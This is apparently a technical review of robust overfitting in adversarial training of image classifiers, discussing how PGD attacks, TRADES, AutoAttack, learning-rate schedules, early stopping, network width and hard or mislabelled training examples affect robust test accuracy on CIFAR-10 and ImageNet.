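# Robust overfitting in adversarial training: the effects of model width, training set size and weight decay

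## Adversarial training and three ways to measure overfitting

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify images correctly even when they have been slightly altered to cause a mistake. During training, an attack algorithm changes each image, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the changed image. The method's best-known weakness is robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in training while accuracy on attacked test images falls. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still counts this among the method's central failures.

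Anyone who trains such a network must choose its width, the number of training images and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Each choice plausibly affects overfitting, but the effect is hard to describe because researchers measure overfitting in several ways, and the measures do not always rise and fall together.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

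Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the perturbation that most increased the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

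Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of adversarial examples. Suppose a unit multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift raises the sum, by ε*mn* in total, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so shifting each by 3% of the brightness range moves the sum by more than 90 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

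This suggested a fast attack, which computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training minimizes) with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and its error under this one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

One step is a weak attack, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that with a large perturbation budget, networks that had trained against it had no resistance to attacks of several steps. They put the whole problem into one formula, which most later work has kept:

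$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The condition under the inner maximum limits the change in each pixel value to ε, the perturbation budget. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that make this highest loss low (the outer minimum).

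For each batch of images, the attack runs with the weights held fixed, and then the training algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, this step lowers the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum. Real networks are not smooth and real attacks find only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily.

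The formula averages over every image the network might be given, but training can only average over the training images, which makes overfitting possible.

### One step of PGD

The usual attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

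The sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and α is the step size. The clipping is the "projection", which moves any value outside the allowed range back to the edge.

If one colour value of a pixel is, for example, 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the attack may move it anywhere between 112 and 128. A random start of +5 puts it at 125. With a step size of 2, a positive gradient then moves it to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the next step would give 129, which is out of bounds, so clipping sets it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 126. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once in this way. Ten steps of 2 can move a value by up to 20 levels, enough to cross the whole allowed interval of 16.

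Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that an adversarial training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computing time as an ordinary training step.

### The usual images and networks

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual budget is 8/255, meaning 8 brightness levels out of 255. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, attacked with ten steps of 2/255 and trained in batches of 128 images, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, still used the same attack, initial learning rate and weight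 decay, but with a shorter schedule.

The networks are mostly residual networks (ResNets), which pass an image through a stack of blocks and add each block's input to its output. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced a version with an adjustable width factor *k*. Each layer produces channels, which are filtered copies of the image. In the original, thinner network, the three groups of blocks have 16, 32 and 64 channels, and *k* multiplies each of these numbers. WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and a width factor of 10, so its groups have 160, 320 and 640 channels.

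The number of parameters grows with the square of the width factor *k*. A layer of 3-by-3 filters needs nine weights for every pair of input and output channels, so doubling both the input and output channels quadruples the weights. At a depth of 40 layers, Zagoruyko and Komodakis counted 0.6 million parameters for *k* = 1, 2.2 million for *k* = 2, 8.9 million for *k* = 4 and 35.7 million for *k* = 8. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, or 730 for every training image in CIFAR-10.

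Mądry and colleagues used a network ten times wider than the standard one. With ordinary training it classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. After adversarial training its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%.

### Weight decay

Weight decay appears in the literature in two forms. As a term in the loss, it adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights *w*, so that training minimises

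$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The gradient of the penalty is λ*w*. A gradient step with learning rate η is therefore

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big(\nabla L(w) + \lambda w\big) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\nabla L(w)$$

which is the other form: shrink every weight by a small fixed proportion, then take the usual step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, give this derivation for plain stochastic gradient descent. The two forms part company in optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient.

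With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.99995 at each step. One pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, so weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about 2% per pass. Momentum, which most recipes add, makes the shrinkage faster. When the schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold, the shrinkage slows tenfold.

Adversarial training already discourages large weights, but a separate weight penalty acts differently, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for logistic regression, the simplest classifier. There, the worst perturbation reduces the classifier's margin, the amount by which it favours the correct label, by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This reduction is inside the loss, so once the margin on the training examples is comfortable, the loss is nearly flat and the pressure on the weights fades. A weight penalty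 is added outside the loss, so it keeps discouraging large weights however confident the classifier becomes.

### TRADES and AutoAttack

Plain adversarial training looks only at attacked images. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits the objective in two:

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

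The left-hand term penalizes wrong answers on the clean image. The other penalizes differences between the prediction *f*(*x*′) on the attacked image and the prediction on the clean one, whether or not that prediction is right. The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and 6 is a common choice. Increasing β from 0.1 to 5 on a small ResNet raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

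In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) write both min-max adversarial training and TRADES as the clean loss plus a weight times the amount by which an attack can increase it. When the weight is 1, the clean loss cancels, leaving the min-max objective. TRADES measures the increase as the change in the model's prediction.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. PGD may miss an adversarial example near an image, so accuracy under any attack overestimates true robustness to some degree. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. Results depend heavily on the step size chosen, and the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes where the network is very confident,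 which leaves the attack without a useful direction for its next step.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that tune their own step size, one of them with a loss unaffected by the scale of the network's outputs; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. A network from Rice and colleagues had accuracies of 57.0%, 53.4%, 53.8% and 61.4% under the four attacks separately and 53.4% under all four together, compared with the 58% originally reported. Accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES. Some defences dropped much further, one of them from 66.9% to 26.9%.

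For ordinary adversarial training, the discrepancy is thus a few points, and a stronger PGD attack narrows it. Bartoldson and colleagues report accuracy about one point higher under their 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Even one point is as large as many of the effects papers report, so a PGD figure from one paper and an AutoAttack figure from another are not comparable.

### Gap, drop and difference

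The **robust generalisation gap** is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, both measured on the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the network at one moment in training) under the same attack. Luo and colleagues define it this way and compute it with ten-step PGD.

The **best-to-final drop** is the highest robust test accuracy at any checkpoint minus the robust test accuracy at the end of training. Rice and colleagues average the final accuracy over the last five epochs (passes through the training images). Because the best value is the highest of many noisy measurements, a small drop can appear even when the underlying accuracy is flat.

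*Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes poor robust generalisation, where error is low on training data but high on test data, from robust overfitting, where test performance worsens as training continues. A network can have a large gap between training and test error from early in training without its test performance ever getting worse.

The **clean–robust difference** is clean test accuracy minus robust test accuracy. People often quote it alongside the other two measures, but both of its terms come from test images, and it can be large even in a network that has memorised nothing. Zhang and colleagues call it the boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within an allowed perturbation of a decision boundary. It was 41.5 points for Mądry and colleagues' network.

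None of these can replace robust test accuracy, which is what a user of the network would care about. Some invented numbers show why. All are percentages or percentage points, and every column except "best" refers to the end of training.

| Network | Clean test | Robust train | Robust test, best | Robust test, final | Gap | Drop | Clean–robust difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 50 | 47 | 15 | 3 | 33 |
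| B | 86 | 90 | 56 | 50 | 40 | 6 | 36 |
| C | 68 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 28 |

Network B classifies more attacked test images correctly than A, both at its best checkpoint and at the end of training, even though it looks worse on all three measures: its gap is 40 points rather than 15, its drop is twice as large, and its clean–robust difference is wider. The gap is larger because robust training accuracy rose by 28 points from A to B, while robust test accuracy rose by only 3. Network C has almost no gap and no drop, but it is the least robust network. Luo and colleagues interpret a smaller gap as a sign of better robust generalisation, which is safe only when robust test accuracy is also considered.

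We can therefore ask how width, training set size and weight decay affect which of these patterns real networks follow. A wider network has more parameters for memorising attacked training images, but also more for representing the complicated decision boundary that robust classification requires, according to Mądry and colleagues. Which effect matters more on test images, and does the answer differ between the best checkpoint and the last? Additional training images might close the gap by making the training set harder to fit, by improving accuracy on new images, or both. How many would be needed? Can weight decay remove the drop without producing a network like C?

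## The learning curves that revealed robust overfitting

Before 2020, most people who trained image classifiers trained them for as long as possible. On ordinary images, a large network could fit its whole training set and its test error would usually keep falling or level off, so the last checkpoint was about as good as any. Rice and colleagues found that training for as long as possible substantially worsens results in adversarial training.

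Their main experiment repeated Mądry and colleagues' on CIFAR-10. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. They also attacked the test images with ten-step PGD, so a poor final result could not be due to a stronger attack at test time.

Robust test error fell to its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run while robust training error kept falling, so the robust generalisation gap widened. The difference between the best and final test error was 8.2 points, which means that under attack the network misclassified about 820 more of the 10,000 test images at the end than at its best.

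Meanwhile, clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone tracking only clean error would have concluded that the extra training helped a little.

### Is the learning-rate schedule to blame?

Because the dip comes right after an abrupt cut in the learning rate, the abruptness is a natural suspect. Rice and colleagues tested this on a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with four gentler schedules:

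- a cut of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a straight line from 0.1 down to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero over 200 epochs
- a single cycle that rose to 0.2 and then fell back to zero

The gentler schedules produced smoother curves, but the networks still overfitted, and none had a best checkpoint as good as the abrupt schedule's. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding overfitting, since its best checkpoint fell near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

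They then adjusted the abrupt schedule itself. With the standard version, the ResNet-18's best robust error was 46.7%. Cutting the learning rate earlier, between epochs 60 and 90, gave 46.9% to 47.4%, and starting from a learning rate of 0.5 gave a much worse 51.0%. Only a slightly deeper cut, to 0.006 instead of 0.01, helped, lowering the best error to 46.0%. These changes affected the best checkpoint's robust error, but the error rose again after the dip in these runs as well.

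Robust overfitting may depend more on the learning rate being low than on how training reaches that rate. The runs on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 run reached only at epoch 100. Robust test error on SVHN began to rise before the learning rate was cut, in one run after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs were below it from the start.

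### The same curves on other datasets

The table gives their results for four datasets. CIFAR-100 has images like those of CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has well over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. "Per pixel" means the usual limit on the change to each pixel value. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. All figures are test errors in per cent, except the drop, which is in percentage points.

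| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Drop | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | per pixel | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | L2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | per pixel | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | per pixel | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
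| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | per pixel | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Robust error rose in every row. On the three small-image datasets, the increase was larger under the per-pixel budget, which was also harder to resist. The size of the budget also matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with per-pixel budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255, and finds severe overfitting at the larger budgets and a milder form at 2/255.

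The ImageNet rows are the least reliable, although they look the most dramatic. Rice and colleagues continued training two ResNet-50s that other researchers had released. The L2 network had already trained for at least 110 epochs, and its performance held steady until they lowered the learning rate to 0.001. They could find no training logs for the per-pixel network, so nobody knows how long it had trained before. Its learning rate was already 0.001, and its performance deteriorated gradually without any further cut.

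The measurements were also very noisy. Over the last five epochs, the robust error of the per-pixel network had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, against 0.4 for CIFAR-10. The best value is the lowest point on this noisy curve, which exaggerates the later rise in error. Measured from the released network's robust error of 66.4%, the rise is 19 points instead of 23. Clean error also rose by 13.5 points, so this network was getting worse at classifying images in general, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. The L2 budget is uncertain too, because the paper gives it as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The ImageNet runs are good evidence that further training can do serious harm, but their rises in robust error should not be ranked against those on the other datasets.

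### Early stopping and the case of TRADES

The obvious remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest robust error. Choosing it by test error would slightly understate the network's error, because the same images would be used to select the network and evaluate it. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the 1,000. Its robust test error was 46.9%, almost the same as the best checkpoint's 46.7%.

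An error rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which was precise enough here. The held-out images were needed only to find when the error began to rise, which was soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate.

The earlier published result for TRADES had also depended on an early checkpoint. Its robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, nearly 11 points below that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and many researchers regarded it as a substantial advance on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, the robust error under their own attack rose from a best of 45.0% to 50.6%. The TRADES paper describes a run of 100 epochs with the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 75, but the released code stopped after 76 epochs, just after the cut, when robust error was near its lowest.

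Rice and colleagues also evaluated plain adversarial training at its best checkpoint, using a Wide ResNet and the 20-step attack from the TRADES evaluation. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published figure for TRADES and lower than the 44.1% at the best checkpoint of their TRADES rerun. Most of the apparent progress had come from comparing an early checkpoint of TRADES with a late checkpoint of plain adversarial training.

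They extended the conclusion to virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms, including methods that denoise a network's internal features or push its outputs on clean and attacked images closer together. Of these methods, they retrained only TRADES, so for the others this bolder claim rests on published numbers. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results later supported the claim for TRADES. The TRADES network and the early-stopped one were within half a point of each other, although they differed in size.

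Early stopping also compared well with other remedies. It gave a robust error of 46.9%, while a ResNet-18 trained to the end with cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, had an error of 48.8%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 49.1%, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights gave 53.0%. The best checkpoints with cutout and mixup had errors of 46.7% and 46.3%, so combining either with early stopping gave about the same result as early stopping alone. Of everything Rice and colleagues tried, including stronger weight decay, only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement. The drop also appeared at every network width they tested.

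### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

The same three researchers had earlier described catastrophic overfitting, a different problem with a similar name. It affects networks trained against a weak attack, typically the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. A network can defeat this attack by shaping the loss so that the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless perturbation, even though damaging ones remain close by. Its accuracy is then very high against the one-step attack but collapses under PGD.

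Running PGD on some of the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD fools the network even on images it has trained on, because the training attack never found the dangerous perturbations. After robust overfitting, the network still resists PGD on its training images, and the problem appears only on new images. A stronger training attack therefore helps against catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting occurs even when the training and test attacks are equally strong.

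Rice and colleagues saw both catastrophic and robust overfitting when they trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack. With a step size of 10/255, the network eventually overfitted catastrophically. A step size of 7/255 avoided this, but the network still showed ordinary robust overfitting, with its robust error under PGD rising from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training.

They could avoid this rise by training for only 50 epochs on the cyclic schedule, which ended at 53.2%. This amounts to early stopping with the stopping point chosen in advance, because the network was undertrained with too few epochs and overfitted with too many.

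### Robust overfitting in 2025 and 2026

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still finds robust overfitting in standard adversarial training. When a ResNet-18 is trained with ten-step PGD, its robust test accuracy jumps after the learning rate cut at epoch 100 and then declines. The same work presents BETA, which gives the attacker and the trainer different objectives, and finds no such decline with it. BETA is much more robust than the older methods at the last checkpoint, but only about as robust when all of them stop early.

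*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also shows robust test accuracy peaking partway through standard PGD training and then falling. In a further experiment, a network learned to match the predictions of a previously trained copy instead of the plain labels. Matching the copy's best checkpoint reduced the overfitting, but matching its last checkpoint made it worse, so overfitting can transfer from one network to another through predictions.

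Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, asked whether the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, makes a difference. They compared four:

- **SGD**, the usual choice, follows the gradient with momentum.
- **AdamW** rescales the step for each weight separately.
- **Muon** reshapes each layer's update so that it has nearly equal strength in all its directions.
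- **SAM** first shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss and uses the gradient from there, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

They trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate after one third and two thirds of the run. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for training and testing with the usual per-pixel budget. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. A negative drop means the final checkpoint was slightly better than the one selected as best.

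| Network | Optimiser | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 45.8 | 41.7 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-18 | AdamW | 39.6 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 43.9 | 43.7 | 0.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | SGD | 44.1 | 37.2 | 6.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | AdamW | 42.5 | 41.4 | 1.1 |
| WRN-34-10 | Muon | 46.7 | 43.8 | 2.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | SAM | 46.1 | 46.2 | −0.1 |
| ViT-B | SGD | 31.0 | 26.2 | 4.8 |
| ViT-B | AdamW | 12.1 | 12.9 | −0.8 |
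| ViT-B | Muon | 30.4 | 19.9 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B | SAM | 28.1 | 28.5 | −0.4 |

SGD produced a drop on all three networks. With Muon, the drop ranged from almost nothing on the ResNet-18 to more than 10 points on the transformer. SAM avoided the drop on both networks where Yan and colleagues tried it, but on the transformer its best checkpoint was less robust than those of SGD and Muon. A small drop can also be misleading, because the transformer trained with AdamW lost no robustness late in training only because it had gained hardly any.

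These networks are weak by current standards, so the exact sizes of the drops may not carry over to better training recipes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 55.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images, compared with the 44.1% that SGD reached here.

Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch, this time against two kinds of attack at once. With SGD, robust accuracy under the per-pixel attack fell from 22.2% at the best checkpoint to 8.4% at the end. They tested only 2,000 images, but sampling error of a point or so cannot explain a fall of nearly 14 points. This makes it more likely that the large ImageNet drops of 2020 were not caused just by noise and restarted training.

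Yan and colleagues used Muon to train a WRN-34-20 against a mixture of per-pixel attacks and L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Between the best and the last checkpoint, its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.9% under the per-pixel attack and from 47.7% to 11.1% under the L1 attack. They call this robust overfitting. A large drop under only one of the two attacks also resembles catastrophic overfitting, and testing the model with a stronger L1 attack on the training images could show which it is. In either case, someone who chose the checkpoint by per-pixel accuracy alone might have missed the problem. Yan and colleagues recommend continuing to stop training early and judging each checkpoint by the share of held-out images that the model classifies correctly under every attack of interest.

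In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks across seven datasets and found that adversarial training improves robustness but widens the gap between training and test performance. This result concerns that gap rather than the drop in test robustness during training, so it does not show how common robust overfitting is.

The learning curves show when robust accuracy falls, but not why. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the cause as still debated and reports a widely held belief that the training sets are too small for robust learning. Consistent with this belief, Huang and colleagues consider training on large numbers of generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far.

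## Which training examples the network memorises

Much of what a network learns during robust overfitting must be specific to the training set. A network memorises an example when it classifies that example correctly only because the example was in the training set. Researchers disagree about which examples networks memorise late in training and why memorising them does harm.

### Training on random labels

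A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. Networks can do this in ordinary training, but adversarial training makes it harder because the network must give the assigned label to an image and every allowed perturbation of it. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a WRN-28-10 could fit random labels under attack on CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

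Plain PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust training accuracy with the true labels. With random labels, TRADES again came close to 100%, but PGD training failed to converge. The network is large enough to memorise random labels under attack, so its size can't explain why PGD training failed.

Dong and colleagues tried larger networks (up to a WRN-70-16), a one-step attack, other optimisers and other learning rates, and none of them helped. PGD training did converge when they cut the budget to 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above. They blame unstable gradients. If *L* is the loss on a clean image and *J* the loss on its attacked version, then for two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂,

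$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K$$

where *K* limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. At each setting of the weights, the attack can move the gradient by at most ε*K*, which gives 2ε*K* for the pair. This extra term does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ come closer together, so a tiny step in the weights may change the gradient abruptly. The inequality only permits such jumps, but Dong and colleagues also measured the gradients and found that they changed much more abruptly in PGD training than in TRADES.

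TRADES avoids the problem because its clean-image term dominates at first. The network memorised the clean images for about 25 epochs, while its robust training accuracy stayed flat, before it began to fit the attacked images. Dong and colleagues reproduced this in PGD training by starting with the clean loss and gradually replacing it with the loss on attacked images. The network then fitted the random labels, so the obstacle is early in training. Low robust training accuracy therefore does not prove that a network is too small.

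The table gives TRADES results in per cent, with and without a combination of data augmentation (random crops and flips) and a weight decay of 0.0002.

| Labels | Augmentation and weight decay | Robust train | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | no | 99.7 | 37.5 |
| True | yes | 97.3 | 49.2 |
| Random | no | 99.6 | 0.2 |
| Random | yes | 69.6 | 0.2 |

Combining such regularisers lowered the fit on random labels by 30 points and the fit on true labels by only 2. This suggests that the combination does limit a network's ability to memorise, although Dong and colleagues conclude that such regularisers do not significantly affect it. Weight decay alone made no difference to the fit on random labels, and augmentation alone lowered it to 86.1%. Longer training might have recovered some of the lost fit.

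### Hard examples

Most labels in real training sets are correct, but some images are much harder to fit than others. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run. The easiest images in each class look alike, while many of the hardest are ambiguous or mislabelled.

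The ranking of training images hardly depends on the network. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, an image's rank differed by about 0.03 on average between a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34, compared with 0.02 between two runs of the same network and about 0.33 between unrelated rankings. The ranking depends more on the attack, since ranks under clean training and PGD training differed by 0.17.

Liu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on only 10,000 images, choosing the easiest, the hardest or a random selection, with equal numbers from each class. Robust test accuracy fell late in training with the random selection, as usual, but not with the easiest images. With the hardest images, it never rose much above the 10% expected from guessing, even with other optimisers or 600 epochs of training. Clean training on the hardest images still gave a useful classifier.

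When a network trained on the full set, its loss on the easy images fell first. Its loss on the hardest images fell mainly in the later phase, as robust test error rose. This timing is consistent with hard examples causing robust overfitting, but it does not prove that they do, because the cut in the learning rate affects the fit to all the images at once.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* by removing hard images from otherwise normal training. They trained a WRN-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, removed the 10,000 images it had misclassified most often, and continued training through the learning-rate cut. Robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4% under A³, an attack that serves the same purpose as AutoAttack, while clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead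 lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

In a related series of runs, removing the hardest images raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy. This accuracy peaked with the hardest 20% removed, and the benefit was smaller at smaller budgets. Hard images therefore lower both the best robust accuracy a network reaches and its accuracy at the end of training.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tested what the labels of the hard images contribute. They either gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels or removed those images from the start. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of PGD training, with robust accuracy measured by A³.

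| Hardest 5,000 images | Clean test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.8 | 46.1 |
| Random labels | 82.3 | 45.7 |
| Removed | 86.0 | 48.8 |

Replacing the labels of these images with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the original labels helped robustness hardly more than random ones did. When Lee and colleagues randomised the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead, robust accuracy declined throughout training.

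They also found that a network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when it trained on them and 0% when it did not. This matches the definition of memorisation, but the gap is partly due to selection, because they had chosen the images that networks most often get wrong.

Lee and colleagues also prove that hard examples reduce robustness in a simple linear classifier, though the proof is weaker evidence than the experiments. They assume that a hard example has no robust feature, only weak features that an attack can reverse and a "memorisation feature" that is reliable in training but not at test time. With *m* normal and *n* hard examples, the classifier weights the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio *m* to *n*, so more hard examples reduce the robust feature's relative weight. Much of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption about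 hard examples. The proof also requires the classifier to have a constant bias towards one class. If the bias is zero, as expected for two equally common and symmetric classes, adding hard examples has no effect on accuracy in their formulas.

### Examples with small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They noticed that under a weak attack, which causes no robust overfitting, nearly all training images have a small loss by the end of training. Under a strong attack, the losses are more spread out, with many large and many small. They therefore trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, leaving out either the large-loss or the small-loss images.

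Removing images with large losses at epoch 100 did not stop robust test accuracy from falling markedly afterwards, but it did not fall when images with small losses were left out from the beginning. These results are presented as learning curves, without final figures.

The set of small-loss images left out of training changes as the network learns. The algorithm checks the losses in each batch and ignores any image whose loss is below the threshold, so an image drops out once the network fits it well enough and comes back if its loss rises again. This limits how closely the network fits the training images in general, so it is not surprising that it stops overfitting. The threshold can also be fairly high. Yu and colleagues later use a cross-entropy loss of 1.5 for CIFAR-10, at which the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%.

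Yu and colleagues then split the small-loss images into those that had a small loss before epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards. Robust overfitting came mainly from the second group. They suggest that as the network grows more robust, the attacks on these images become too weak for it to learn anything useful from them.

Discarding images wastes data, so they tried two ways of raising the small losses instead. Loss scaling scales each small loss up to the threshold. Weight perturbation works like SAM, but uses only the small-loss images to choose a shift in the weights that raises their loss. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the ResNet-18.

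| Method | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 42.1 |
| Loss scaling | 56.9 | 56.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| Weight perturbation | 58.5 | 57.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

Loss scaling almost eliminated the drop, but under AutoAttack the network is far less robust than the ordinary one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they designed loss scaling only to verify the cause of overfitting. Even for that purpose it is weak evidence, because the network had so little robustness to lose. Weight perturbation improves both checkpoints, and its benefit remains under AutoAttack. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) shows that it also makes the network fit the training images less closely. By the end of ordinary adversarial training, more than 40% of the images had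 a loss below 0.5, compared with about 20% under weight perturbation.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

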